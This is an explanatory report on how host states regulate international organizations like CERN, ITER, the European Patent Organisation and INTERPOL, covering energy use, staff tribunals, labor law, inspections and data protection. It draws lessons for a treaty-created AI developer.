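The usual measure of a data center's efficiency is its power usage effectiveness, which is all the electricity it uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. CERN aims for about 1.1 at its Prévessin data center. At full load, the computers would use 12 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment would need only about 1.2 more. At a ratio of 1.5, which CERN gives as typical of large data centers, that equipment would need 6 megawatts. CERN's older data center at Meyrin, in a building from the 1970s, has a ratio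 of just under 1.5.

The new center can also recover waste heat, but it did not do so when it opened. CERN planned to connect the system in the winter of 2026–2027 to help heat all the buildings at Prévessin. Together with a similar project at Meyrin, this should save 25 to 30 GWh a year from 2027. CERN has also prepared equipment at another site to heat a residential area near Ferney-Voltaire, in France, with about 20 GWh a year from the collider's cooling towers. A host state could ask an AI developer for a similar arrangement, so that people living nearby get some direct benefit from the site.

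CERN's environment report describes the center's energy use but not its permits. The center is in France, so French building rules are the obvious ones to check. CERN says it gives the local authorities a noise assessment with its construction permit application for any significant new project. A noise assessment would matter for an AI site too, since cooling equipment runs day and night and caused one of the noise complaints at CERN.

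Training advanced AI models takes far more power than the Prévessin data center, whose computers at full load would use about 105 GWh a year, or 8% of the electricity CERN used in 2024. CERN used an average of about 147 megawatts that year, so its dealings with power suppliers may be a better guide for an AI developer than its data center. The developer's founders could negotiate immunity from national courts, but they would still need a grid connection from a company like RTE, which has to follow national law and may have to put its plans to a public debate.

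## Employment law for staff and for contractors' workers

A firm that sends electricians to CERN has to follow national law, and an electrician with a pay grievance can take the firm to a labor court. CERN's immunity prevents an engineer on its own payroll from taking CERN to one. Some of the hardest cases at international organizations have involved people who were not clearly either staff or contractors' workers.

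### How staff bring a claim

Staff who think an organization has broken its employment rules must first appeal inside the organization. They can then go to an administrative tribunal, an international court for disputes between organizations and their employees. The European Patent Organisation (EPO), like CERN, uses the tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency. This tribunal began in 1927 as the tribunal of the League of Nations. ILO (2015) explains that ILO officials need an independent tribunal because the ILO's immunity prevents them from suing it in national courts.

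The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2017) described the steps at the EPO:

1. The employee lodges an objection with the EPO's President.
2. If the President rejects it, an internal appeals committee examines the case and gives advice.
3. The President considers the advice and makes a final decision.
4. The employee can challenge that decision before the ILO tribunal.

Employees cannot skip the internal steps. UN inspectors Roscher and Miranda-Hita (2023) report that the same is true across the UN system in *Review of the internal pre-tribunal stage appeal mechanisms*.

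The *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization* gives employees 90 days after the final decision to file a complaint. If the organization takes no decision on a claim within 60 days, the employee can go to the tribunal within the next 90 days. An employee who submitted a claim on 1 March and heard nothing could file from 30 April to 29 July. The statute sets no deadline for completing an internal appeal already under way, and such appeals can take years.

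If the employee wins, the tribunal orders the organization to withdraw its decision or do what it had promised. If that is impossible or inadvisable, the tribunal awards compensation instead, so an employee who proves unfair dismissal may get money rather than the job back. The judgment is final. A disputed decision or rule stays in force while the case continues.

The tribunal has seven judges of different nationalities, all qualified for the highest judicial office in their countries. The ILO's conference appoints them for five-year terms, renewable once, and three of them usually hear a case. The organization facing the complaint pays for the hearing but does not choose the judges.

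Any intergovernmental organization can ask to join the ILO tribunal, so a treaty-created AI developer would not need to build its own. It could also leave later, after explaining its reasons, describing what would replace the tribunal and reporting any consultation with staff. The statute gives the ILO's governing body no clear power to refuse. Leaving is harder for the EPO because its founding treaty names the ILO tribunal, so management cannot switch to another one on its own.

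Staff unions have criticized the tribunal. Union Syndicale's *ILO Tribunal* objects that the tribunal has held no oral hearings since 1989 and cannot enforce its judgments. The lack of hearings may matter less in disputes about what a rule means. Enforcement is a bigger problem because organizations are usually also immune from execution.

The tribunal has also been criticized for delay. In about 2015 SUEPO, the EPO's main staff union, estimated that the tribunal would need more than six years to clear its backlog. That estimate is now old and came from a frequent litigant. A complaint filed against the EPO in September 2019 took just under 22 months to reach judgment, in July 2021.

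### Waite and Kennedy: working for an organization without being its staff

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, British programmers, worked for 13 years at the European Space Agency's operations center in Darmstadt, Germany, without a contract with the agency. A British company placed them there in 1977, and a company in Dublin took over their contracts two years later. From 1982 they worked through their own companies, based first in Manchester and then in Jersey. In October 1990 the Dublin company told them the arrangement would end in December.

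Waite and Kennedy sued the agency in the Darmstadt labor court under a German law on temporary work, which requires a firm that hires out workers commercially to have a permit. If the firm has none, its contract with the worker is void and the business using the worker becomes the employer. They argued that the agency had therefore become their employer, and that the Dublin company could not end their jobs.

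The agency pleaded immunity and its council refused to waive it. The German courts dismissed the case without deciding who the employer was. Waite and Kennedy pointed out that the agency's predecessor had accepted German jurisdiction over staff who could not use its internal appeals board. The lower courts replied that the agency was a new organization and had not inherited this commitment. Founders who reorganize an existing body should therefore repeat any such clause in the new treaty.

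Waite and Kennedy then complained that Germany had denied them access to a court, a right under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They had to complain about Germany because the agency is not a party to the Convention. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights set out how to judge such cases. A state may limit access to its courts if the limit has a legitimate aim, is proportionate to it and leaves the essence of the right intact. Immunity has a legitimate aim because it protects organizations from interference by individual governments. Whether it is proportionate depends largely on whether the person had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting the right.

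The Court found that Waite and Kennedy could instead have gone to the agency's appeals board, which was independent and could decide whether they counted as staff, or sued the firms that had hired them out. It added that the proportionality test could not be used to force an organization into national litigation over employment conditions set by national labor law. The Court unanimously found no violation. The European Commission of Human Rights had earlier reached the same conclusion by 17 votes to 15.

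Both alternatives were weaker than what Waite and Kennedy had asked for. The appeals board might have decided that they were not staff, and the Court did not ask whether the board would have applied the German law on temporary work. A successful claim against the firms would have brought damages but not a job at the agency. Suing the firms was still a real option, since two other workers at the agency, Beer and Regan, who had brought a parallel case, later settled with their firms before a German labor court, according to a survey of the case law by the European Court of Human Rights (2025).

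The survey lists several later employment cases, none of which ended in a finding against a state:

- In *Chapman v. Belgium* (2013), a man who wanted recognition as a permanent employee of NATO had sued in Belgium without trying NATO's appeals board. The Court held that the board was a sufficient alternative.
- In *Klausecker v. Germany* (2015), the EPO had refused to hire a disabled man as a patent examiner. As an outside candidate, he could not use the internal appeal or the ILO tribunal, but the EPO had offered him arbitration, and the Court found that reasonable.
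- In *Kokashvili v. Georgia* (2015), an office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had ended a woman's contract after she obtained maternity leave. Georgian courts ruled on the case under Georgian labor law, but the foreign ministry intervened and nobody enforced the judgment. The Court found no violation because she could have appealed inside the organization.

The European Court of Human Rights looks more at whether an alternative remedy exists than at how good it is. In *Perez v. Germany* (2015), a former UN employee complained of serious faults in the UN's internal procedure, and independent experts had confirmed such faults. The Court did not decide whether they made the procedure inadequate, because she had not first tried a constitutional complaint in Germany. In a case about the Srebrenica massacre, the Court accepted the UN's immunity even though the victims'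 relatives had no other remedy. However, that case concerned peacekeeping under the Security Council's authority.

An organization that gives its staff a tribunal is therefore fairly safe from national labor courts in Europe. But job applicants and agency workers may have no right to use that tribunal. A standing offer of arbitration, like the one the EPO made to Klausecker, would close most of that gap with little burden on the organization.

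### The strike rules at the European Patent Organisation

Individual employees can usually go to a tribunal, but a trade union may not be able to. This became important in 2013, when the EPO, which has a large office in Rijswijk, near The Hague, changed its rules during a series of strikes. Its staff regulations now recognized a right to strike but defined a strike as a collective work stoppage of limited duration over conditions of employment. A circular from the President added further restrictions:

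- A group of employees could call a strike only if it represented at least 10% of the staff.
- The EPO itself organized the strike vote, and at least 40% of those entitled to vote had to take part.
- A strike could last no more than a month.
- Employees who deliberately worked slowly or did only what the rules required had no protection.

SUEPO and its Dutch branch asked a court in The Hague for an urgent order against the new rules. They also complained that the EPO was obstructing their work and shutting them out of collective bargaining. In January 2014 the judge rejected the EPO's plea of immunity but turned down the unions' claims. In February 2015 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ruled for the unions and ordered the EPO to let them use its email system, to admit them to collective bargaining and to stop applying two parts of the strike rules.

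The unions mainly argued that collective rights need a collective remedy. They could not bring a case before the ILO tribunal themselves. An individual member could challenge a penalty for striking, but only after it was imposed, and it was hard to see how one employee could enforce a right to collective bargaining. The Court of Appeal agreed. It accepted that the lack of a remedy for unions was not enough to defeat immunity, but pointed out that the rights were fundamental and that the unions had made a credible case of serious, systematic violations.

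The EPO replied that the members' remedies were enough. An employee who lost pay for striking could challenge both the deduction and the rule behind it, and staff representatives could go to the tribunal on behalf of all staff. The Dutch government joined the case on the EPO's side. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' summary of the ruling, *Dutch courts have no jurisdiction in European Patent Organisation dispute* (2017), the foreign minister thought the appeal judgment conflicted with the country's treaty obligations to respect immunity.

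On 20 January 2017 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands overturned both earlier rulings and held that the Dutch courts had no jurisdiction. It reasoned that freedom of association does not automatically give a union its own right to go to court. The members' remedies were "inferior to those under national law" but still a reasonable alternative, and a remedy can be effective even if people can use it only after a violation. On collective bargaining, the unions had not shown that the EPO's staff committee would be unable to raise the matter at the tribunal.

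*Dutch Supreme Court upholds immunity of the European Patent Organization* (2017), a commentary on Utrecht University's UCALL Blog, notes that the case drew attention to poor employment conditions at the EPO. In May 2017 SUEPO, an EPO trade union, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the Netherlands. It argued that the Dutch government should either lift the EPO's immunity or take the EPO to international arbitration, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EPO trade union files complaint against The Netherlands*. The European Court's survey of employment cases up to July 2025 does not mention a ruling on the complaint.

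### What the tribunal later decided

Meanwhile, two EPO employees were testing the alternative on which the Supreme Court had relied. They had challenged the strike rules internally in September 2013. The EPO rejected their challenges, reasoning that the rules had not affected them because they had not taken part in the strike. In 2017 the tribunal sent part of the case back because the wrong authority had decided it. The EPO had to reconsider the rest because its appeals committee had been improperly composed. The EPO made its final decision only in September 2019, and awarded each employee €450 for the delay.

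In *G. (Nos. 7 and 8) and V. (No. 8) v. EPO*, the ILO Administrative Tribunal set aside the whole circular on 7 July 2021. The judges held that employees should be able to organize their own strike vote and decide how long a strike lasts. They also found that the 10% threshold violated the rights of smaller groups, and that go-slows and working to rule are legitimate forms of industrial action. Each complainant received €2,000 in damages and €800 in costs. The case took seven years and ten months, six of them inside the EPO.

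The tribunal also accepted, over the EPO's long-standing objection, that employees could challenge the circular without first striking and losing pay, because it restricted their right to strike as soon as it took effect. This makes the tribunal a better alternative than the Supreme Court had assumed in 2017, at least for rules that harm staff immediately. The ruling also partly addresses Union Syndicale's complaint that staff could no longer challenge general rules directly.

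By 2022 the tribunal had dealt with several of the matters on which the Dutch appeal court had ruled in 2015:

| Subject | Court of Appeal in The Hague, 2015 | ILO tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a strike in the staff regulations | EPO must stop applying it | Left in place in 2021 |
| President's power to add strike rules | EPO must stop applying it | Set aside the circular made under this power in 2021 |
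| Limits on internal email | EPO must give the unions access | Found the 2013 limits unlawful in 2022 |
| Collective bargaining | EPO must admit the unions | Not at issue in the 2021 case |

The tribunal left the staff regulations in place because its case law is unclear on whether it can annul them. It thought all seven judges should decide the question, but they could not sit together at the time. Founders can avoid this doubt by stating in the staff rules that the tribunal may annul any rule that violates staff rights.

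Staff won all five cases about the right to strike in that session, according to Union Syndicale's *Right of strike breached at the EPO*. In two of them, the EPO had deducted a twentieth of monthly pay for each day on strike, although it normally calculated pay for an incomplete month in thirtieths. Someone earning €6,000 a month would have lost €300 a day instead of €200. The EPO later repaid the excess, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ILOAT cases*, although nobody could have seized its assets to enforce the judgments. Of the 43 judgments in the session, 25 concerned the EPO, which suggests that its internal procedure was failing to settle many disputes.

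These results partly support the Supreme Court, since staff eventually won a remedy without help from a national court. But the circular remained in force for eight years, and €2,000 is little compensation for losing the use of a right for that long. The unions had asked the Dutch courts for an urgent order, which the ILO tribunal could not have given them. The internal procedure was also less independent than it looked in 2017. In a 2022 judgment, the tribunal found that the EPO had restricted the staff's choice of members for the appeals committee and other official bodies (Wolters Kluwer, *ILOAT sees more violations of staff rights at European Patent Office*).

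A 2017 report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe recommended giving unions access to organizations' internal remedies and allowing appeals against the tribunals' decisions. Giving unions access would have dealt directly with the problem at the EPO. Appeals would help correct mistakes but could make slow cases even slower.

A host state can also negotiate over union rights in advance. In the 1990s the European Southern Observatory, a European organization with telescopes in Chile, agreed to reflect Chilean union and bargaining rights in its rules for local staff. Such a clause brings the host's standards into the organization's internal law, and the organization can keep its immunity. The clause should state whether the rules must follow later changes in the host's labor law, and where a union can complain if the organization refuses to bargain. If unions have nowhere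 to complain, the same dispute could arise as at the EPO.

### Choosing French or Swiss law for a CERN contract

Contractors' workers keep the protection of national law, but on CERN's site that could mean the law of two countries. A treaty between Switzerland and France, the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (Swiss Federal Council, 1965), applies Swiss law on the Swiss part of the site and French law on the French part, subject to CERN's agreements with the two states. A cleaner who crosses the border during a shift would therefore work under two sets of rules on pay and breaks. The treaty's wording supports the territorial view of host-state law, although CERN is not a party to the treaty.

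A 2010 protocol avoids this by applying the law of the country where most of the work is likely to take place. It came into force on 15 January 2014 and covers contracts that CERN put out to tender after that date. The chosen law governs minimum pay, working hours, safety, paid leave, temporary agency work, equal treatment, and the protection of pregnant women, new mothers, children and young people. Hiring, dismissal and staff representation still follow the ordinary territorial rules.

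CERN decides where most of the work will take place. Depending on the contract, it can consider the number of workstations, the number and length of the jobs, the installations that need servicing, the number or floor area of the premises, or the distribution points. It must base its decision on objective, measurable facts, and it announces the decision in its call for tenders so that bidders can take it into account.

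Suppose CERN wants to hire a firm with 50 cleaners, 30 with workstations in France and 20 with workstations in Switzerland. If CERN counted workstations, French law would apply, because 60% of them are in France. If it measured floor area instead, Swiss law would apply, because 44,000 of the buildings' 80,000 square meters, or 55%, are in Switzerland.

If 50 cleaners each work 1,600 hours a year, and minimum pay is €12 an hour under the French rules and €24 under the Swiss ones, the wage bill would be at least €960,000 a year under French law and €1.92 million under Swiss law. These figures are illustrative, but minimum pay is much higher in Geneva than in France. CERN therefore has a financial interest in a choice that it makes itself. The protocol does not rank the criteria or give workers a procedure for contesting the result, so a union would probably have to ask one of the host states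 to raise the matter with CERN.

If CERN counted workstations, the contract would work like this:

- All 50 cleaners would come under the French rules on minimum pay and hours, including the 20 in Swiss buildings. They would keep any better rights they already had under their existing employment contracts.
- French law would still apply if most of the work later moved to Switzerland, even after CERN renewed the contract.
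- A subcontractor working on both sides would also follow French law. A subcontractor washing windows only in Switzerland would follow Swiss law, so two people cleaning the same room could have different minimum wages.
- If the cleaners needed work permits under French law, they would apply only to the French authorities, and the permits would cover the whole CERN site. Residence permits would still follow the ordinary rules of each country.

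For this contract, a French labor inspector could examine the cleaners' working hours even in a Swiss building, and the French authorities would prosecute any violation. Immigration officers have the same access to the site. Inspectors from the two countries must visit together if their national law requires it.

Under the protocol, a temporary worker could enforce French or Swiss rules on agency work against the agency. But if the worker claimed that the organization was the real employer, as Waite and Kennedy did, the organization would probably make the same plea of immunity.

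### Labor inspectors at ITER

ITER's site is entirely in France, so there is no need to choose between two countries' laws. The health and safety rules that ITER's founding treaty makes binding come mainly from the French Labor Code. According to Grammatico-Vidal, they apply to everyone working at the site, whoever employs them, including ITER's own staff.

The inspector still needs permission to enter the site, which is inviolable. ITER's headquarters agreement allowed for additional protocols on inspections, and in January 2009 ITER's Director-General and the French research minister signed one for labor inspectors through an exchange of letters. According to the ITER Organization, the French parliament approved it on 16 April 2010 and the government published it that July. The headquarters agreement had taken effect in April 2008, so French safety law applied for about two years before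 parliament approved the protocol. Founders could avoid such a gap by including access for labor inspectors in the headquarters agreement itself.

Outside health and safety, the law that applies to workers at ITER still depends on who employs them. ITER's direct employees and the people its members send on long-term secondment count as ITER staff. They have the organization's legal status, and its internal rules govern most of their employment, although some French social provisions also apply to those on secondment. A welder whose company works for one of the members' national agencies has no such status and remains under ordinary French law, including on pay. ITER also has a document on working conditions for everyone working under its responsibility, but French legislation prevails over it for workers ITER does not employ, so ITER cannot use its own rules to lower their legal protection.

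Separate agreements with the host state can fill gaps in what an organization offers its staff. In 2011 ITER and France agreed that ITER staff could join a voluntary pension scheme within French social security, and the French parliament approved the agreement in July 2013. The scheme could help an engineer who spends only a few years at ITER and would otherwise have a gap in a French pension record.

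As with nuclear safety, ITER keeps its immunity from prosecution when it admits labor inspectors. Inspections may still protect workers better than the threat of prosecution would, since they can lead ITER to repair a scaffold before anyone falls from it.

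## Personal data rules, supervision and transfers from the EU

A data protection authority has to read an organization's files, which treaties usually make inviolable wherever they are, whereas the labor inspectors whom ITER admits can see whether a scaffold is safe. The people affected by how an organization handles personal data are often outsiders. For example, if INTERPOL, the international police organization, circulates false information about someone, police may arrest that person at a border because of a file that no national regulator can inspect.

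### INTERPOL's files and the French law of 1978

INTERPOL has been based in France since 1946. On 6 January 1978 France passed a law on computer files that gave people a right of access to information about themselves and created a national regulator, the CNIL. INTERPOL's 1972 headquarters agreement had no provision on the subject. The CNIL argued that its powers covered INTERPOL under the principle of territoriality, while INTERPOL insisted that no national body could supervise an international organization. According to a report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (Didier, 1983), INTERPOL proposed a supervisory commission within the organization, while the French government wanted an international commission of outsiders.

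The new headquarters agreement, signed on 3 November 1982, combined the two. Article 8 put the files under "internal control" by INTERPOL, but according to general rules that INTERPOL and France fixed in an exchange of letters. The Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre le Gouvernement* (1983) reproduces the letters, which set up a commission of five:

- INTERPOL chose one independent member and France chose another.
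- Those two chose the chair, who had to have held high judicial office. If they could not agree, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration would decide.
- INTERPOL's Executive Committee appointed one of its own members.
- The chair picked a computer expert from five candidates proposed by INTERPOL.

INTERPOL helped choose at least three of the commission's five members, so the French government was only partly right to call it independent.

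The commission checked that personal information was accurate, that INTERPOL kept it for a stated purpose and a limited time, and that it complied with INTERPOL's constitution, which rules out political, military, religious and racial matters. Any national or permanent resident of a member state could ask the commission to check their file. The commission would confirm that it had done so but not reveal what the file contained. Didier noted that national police bureaus did not have to correct their own copies, and that the letters gave the commission no express power to start a check on its own initiative. Didier also believed that INTERPOL had to make any correction the commission asked for, but the letters are less definite. They provide that the commission reports to the Executive Committee so that the competent bodies can make the necessary changes.

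Until the new agreement took effect, according to Didier, the 1978 law continued to apply to INTERPOL. France had therefore taken the territorial view.

INTERPOL's *Agreement between the International Criminal Police Organization*, signed in 2008, replaced the 1982 agreement and contains no clause on the control of files. French law applies on the premises except where the agreement provides otherwise. INTERPOL may make internal regulations, but the agreement does not provide that they override French law in the way that UN regulations can override American law in New York. The 2008 text therefore reopens the question that the 1982 agreement had settled. France nevertheless seems content with the commission. In a 2016 exchange of letters, published in the Journal officiel de la République française's *Decree No. 2016-326 of 17 March 2016* (2016), it agreed that disputes about data in INTERPOL's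 information system may go to the commission and are excluded from the arbitration available for other private disputes.

The commission has become stronger. Under its 2016 statute (INTERPOL, 2016), it has unlimited access to the information system and makes final, binding decisions on requests to see, correct or delete data. Its seven members may not take instructions from any government. INTERPOL's General Assembly, in which every member country has a vote, elects all seven for five years and can re-elect them once for three more. The Executive Committee no longer has a seat, so the commission is more independent of INTERPOL's management. But France can no longer choose a member, and the countries whose police supply the data now elect the people who review it.

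INTERPOL's members can also change the commission's powers without a new agreement with France. Under the amended statute (INTERPOL, 2025), the commission decides requests for the purposes of international police cooperation. That qualification was not in the 2016 text and could narrow the commission's role. IELR's *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules on the Processing of* (2026) calls the changes to the statute controversial. European criminal defense lawyers argue in ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) that INTERPOL needs further reform because abuses of its systems still cause significant public concern. A host state that accepts a commission in place of its own regulator should therefore write the commission's membership and powers into the treaty if it wants a lasting say in them.

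### Whether the GDPR applies to international organizations

France's dispute with INTERPOL has since returned on a larger scale. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It mentions international organizations repeatedly but does not state whether they have to follow it. Kuner sets out the arguments on each side:

| Point | The GDPR does not apply | The GDPR can apply |
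|---|---|---|
| Wording | It treats organizations like non-EU countries, as bodies under a different legal system | It lists exemptions from its scope, and organizations are not among them |
| Data passed between organizations | No specific argument | Article 44 covers EU data that one organization passes to another, so lawmakers were concerned about how organizations handle it |
| International law | The EU must observe it in full, so lawmakers did not mean to regulate bodies governed by it | The EU's Court of Justice has let EU fundamental rights prevail over it, and data protection is one of them |
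| Territory | EU law has effects abroad only in extreme situations, according to an adviser to the Court | EU data protection law often applies because of some territorial link with the EU |
| Variety | No specific argument | "International organization" has no agreed definition and covers very different bodies, so a blanket exclusion is unlikely |

On the second position, a lawyer would first ask whether an organization's activity falls within the GDPR's ordinary scope and then consider its immunities. The territorial argument matters most for bodies such as the EPO, which has its headquarters in Munich, because EU law would not need to apply abroad to cover them. The argument from Article 44 is weaker than it looks, since lawmakers may have wanted only to stop senders of data from using organizations to get around the rules. The EU AI Act, by contrast, expressly mentions international organizations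 in its provisions on scope.

The European Commission has said informally that the GDPR does not apply directly to international organizations because they generally have immunities, but that its transfer rules do cover data sent to them from the EU. Kuner, who thinks immunity bars only enforcement, finds this reasoning unconvincing and wants the Commission to publish and explain its position. In November 2019 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, stated that the GDPR applies "without prejudice to the provisions of international law", including immunities. Kuner considers this obvious. Under the Board's statement, a regulator should not fine an immune organization, but the organization's lawyers still cannot be sure whether it is breaking the law.

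The immunities fit awkwardly into EU law. Most are granted by member states, not by the EU, which is not a party to the UN conventions of 1946 and 1947. Not every member state has granted immunities to every organization. Kuner suggests that, because the EU and its members owe each other a duty of sincere cooperation, the EU should not interpret the GDPR in a way that forces France, for example, to break a treaty promise of immunity to an organization. This is a good reason to respect the immunity, but again it does not settle whether the GDPR applies.

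### How the transfer rules reach an organization indirectly

Kuner distinguishes "hard" enforcement, a direct order from a court or data protection authority, from indirect, "soft" enforcement. National authorities and courts enforce the GDPR, so the immunities that member states have granted usually stop hard enforcement. In Kuner's examples of soft enforcement, an EU agency may make GDPR compliance a condition of funding, or a company may demand a compliance clause in its service contract. New York's pressure on the UN over fire safety was also soft enforcement in this sense.

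"Soft" is a misleading word when data leaves the EU, because the sender is under a legal duty. Suppose a public health institute in Spain wants to send patient records to a UN agency for a study:

1. The GDPR binds the institute, including its chapter on transfers to non-EU countries and international organizations.
2. The institute looks for an adequacy decision, a European Commission finding that the recipient protects personal data at a level essentially equivalent to the EU's. If one covers the agency, the institute can send the records without further authorization.
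3. If there is none, the institute needs other safeguards. As a public body, it can make an administrative arrangement with the agency. A private company would be more likely to use contract clauses.
4. The institute asks the agency to promise rights for the patients, independent oversight, a way to complain and limits on passing the records to others.
5. If the agency refuses, the institute must rely on one of the GDPR's exceptions or keep the records. If it sends them anyway, the Spanish regulator can act against the institute, which has no immunity.

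The transfer rules can also affect an organization's own files. If the organization stores its files with a cloud company in Ireland, the company is subject to those rules when it sends personal data back. The company may then ask the organization for contractual promises before returning the data.

The exceptions help in some cases. Kuner points out that a humanitarian organization could receive data about someone physically unable to consent if this is in the person's vital interest. This exception is better suited to emergencies, such as treating an unconscious patient, than to routine transfers, such as sending records every month.

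Administrative arrangements look more promising, but the GDPR is unclear about them. It requires "enforceable and effective" rights but also allows arrangements that are not legally binding. Kuner (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 2/2020*, asks how a non-binding arrangement could create an enforceable right. But immunities may prevent an organization from signing a binding one, so Kuner asked the EDPB to state that a non-binding one would be enough in that case. The organization could also run the complaints procedure itself. Limits on sharing data are another problem, because a second organization that needs the records may refuse to accept obligations under the GDPR.

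Organizations also fear that a judge will treat such a promise as a waiver of immunity. Suppose an organization signs a contract that requires it to comply with the GDPR, is governed by Irish law, and lets people named in its files enforce the privacy clauses. If one of those people sues in Dublin and the organization pleads immunity, the claimant can reply that the organization had already accepted both the law and the remedy. Under the UN's convention a waiver must be express, so the UN should win such a case. Other agreements give less protection. INTERPOL's 2008 agreement with France removes its immunity when a waiver "expressly results from clauses in a contract", so the wording of a supplier's standard terms could affect whether INTERPOL keeps its immunity.

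### The dispute between the UN and the European Data Protection Board

The UN's legal counsel, Miguel de Serpa Soares, had been raising these problems with the Board since 2020. He noted in another letter, the United Nations' *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law* (6 February 2024), that the EU had accepted early on that its data protection law does not apply directly to the UN system. He objected to its "indirect application" by third parties, who feel obliged to make UN bodies follow EU rules.

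The UN bases its position on its treaties, under which its data counts as its property and archives, wherever it is and whoever holds it. This property is exempt from interference by legislative action as well as by courts and officials. The word "legislative" is some of the best support for the treaty-only view, because it suggests that a state may not even make rules for this property. De Serpa Soares added that the UN Charter prevails over the members' other treaties, including those of the EU.

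In the letter, De Serpa Soares criticized two documents from a task force on transfers to international organizations. The first was a model administrative arrangement for EU institutions. He objected to its regulating how organizations pass data on, and said its provisions on oversight and complaints were incompatible with the UN's status. The second was a European Commission draft of standard contract clauses. Under these clauses, national law would govern the contract, courts and arbitrators would have to interpret it in line with the GDPR, and individuals could enforce their GDPR rights against the organization. He expected suppliers to insist on the clauses once the Commission adopted them. He also made clear that the UN's participation in the task force did not mean it agreed to any text. He asked the Board for guidelines assuring senders that they could lawfully transfer data to the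 UN, and for a statement that neither document was meant for UN bodies.

Talus (2024), who chairs the Board, replied on 23 May that anyone subject to EU law must follow the transfer rules, including when the recipient is an international organization. The Board's guidance already allowed for organizations' special status, for example by accepting independent oversight and redress from bodies other than national regulators and courts. The contract clauses were an informal first draft, which the Commission had begun at the request of international organizations that receive data from suppliers in the EU. No organization would have to use them, and several wanted the work to continue. Talus agreed that taking part in the task force did not mean accepting its documents, but she did not promise the guidelines or respond to the argument about the Charter.

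To protect its patients, a hospital must be able to ask what a recipient will do with their records, and the EU can hardly exempt it from that duty just because the recipient is immune. But an organization gains little from the clauses being optional if its cloud supplier refuses to work without them. The Board's acceptance of other oversight bodies is probably the most useful part of the reply, because it allows an organization to offer an independent body of its own instead of submitting to a national regulator.

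### The European Patent Organisation's own rules

The EPO has built such a system. The office receives names, addresses, nationalities and payment details from patent applicants, and witness statements in its files can contain sensitive information. Its Administrative Council, which represents the 39 member states, adopted the Data Protection Rules as part of the organization's internal law. The rules closely follow the regulation that the EU applies to its own institutions, and their definitions of personal data, processing and consent match the GDPR's. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (2025) describes the system in detail.

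Patent law takes precedence over these rules. The EPO normally publishes an application about 18 months after filing and must keep it public. An inventor named in it therefore cannot have their name erased, but an inventor who has waived the right to be mentioned can keep the designation out of the public file. The EPO keeps most other files for at least five years, and nobody can have personal data deleted from them during that time. The Commission accepted these limits as necessary for a public patent system.

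The President of the European Patent Office (EPO) is responsible for how the office uses personal data, and can delegate decisions to senior managers. A Data Protection Officer monitors them. The President appoints the officer for a renewable term of three to five years, but may not give the officer instructions or dismiss the officer for doing the job. The President must consult the Data Protection Board, a separate body within the EPO's system, before removing the officer. The officer can enter any EPO office and see all relevant data, including the personal data itself. The officer can also open investigations, including after a tip from outside, and carried out three audits in 2023 and four in 2024.

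The board consists of three outside experts with judicial qualifications or proven experience in data protection. None may have worked for the EPO in the previous ten years. The President appoints them for renewable three-year terms. German law governs their contracts, and the EPO may end a contract early only for a serious cause, such as repeated breaches of duty.

If the officer finds that a department has kept job applicants' medical records without a legal basis, for example, the case would go through these steps:

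1. The officer writes a report and recommends a remedy, such as stopping the practice.
2. The board reviews the findings and the remedy, and can require changes to both.
3. Once the board has validated the remedy, it binds the President and the managers responsible.
4. The officer checks, normally after six months, whether they have carried it out, and reports to the President each year.

Individuals can also complain to the board, and can rely on the rules and any validated remedy in the EPO's independent redress procedures. EPO employees may also have access to the ILO tribunal, but outsiders such as inventors do not, so the board's independence is especially important for them. The board does not hear complaints about data that the Boards of Appeal, the EPO's internal patent courts, use in their judicial work. The EPO adopted separate rules on independent oversight of this data use in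 December 2024.

The weak point is that the President is responsible for the data, appoints the officer and the board, and decides whether to renew their terms. The ban on instructions and the protection against dismissal help, but a board member who wants another three-year term has some reason to avoid displeasing the President. At INTERPOL, the management does not choose the people who decide complaints, and those people can be reappointed only once. The EPO could adopt similar safeguards by letting its Administrative Council appoint the board for a single, longer term.

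### The adequacy decision of 15 July 2025

The European Commission adopted its adequacy decision for the EPO on 15 July 2025. According to the EPO, earlier decisions had covered only countries outside the EU. A company in Munich can now send personal data to the EPO without special clauses or further authorization. The EPO's service providers in the EU can do the same, and they no longer need the kind of contractual promises that the UN objects to.

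The test is whether the EPO's system as a whole protects people at a level "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission looked at the rules, how the EPO applies them and supervises compliance, and the limits on public authorities' access to the data. The EPO did not have to copy the GDPR article by article or accept a national regulator, so the test resembles homologation at CERN.

The European Data Protection Board gave its view in *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), before the Commission decided. According to CADE Project's *EDPB adopts key opinions on data transfers and adequacy decisions*, the Board welcomed the draft and found that the EPO's framework largely aligned with EU standards. This falls short of full approval, but the adequacy test does not require identical rules.

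The decision also bears on the older debate about whether the GDPR applies to international organizations. If it applied to the EPO in the ordinary way, sending a file across Munich to the EPO would look like a disclosure between two bodies inside the EU. The Commission treats it as an international transfer, which fits its informal view that international organizations are outside the GDPR. But the Commission added that the decision does not affect the GDPR's direct application to "such entities" if they meet its territorial conditions. It is unclear whether "such entities" means only the senders or the EPO as well.

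An adequacy decision also gives the Commission lasting influence over the EPO. The Commission will review the decision periodically together with the EPO, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission validates transfer of data with European Patent Organisation* (2025), and the GDPR requires such a review at least every four years. If protection declines, the Commission can suspend or repeal the decision without entering the EPO's premises or taking it to court. The EPO's suppliers and the EU's national patent offices would then need another legal basis for sending it data. The EPO therefore has a strong reason to keep its rules close to the EU's as EU rules change, although the Commission cannot order it to do so.

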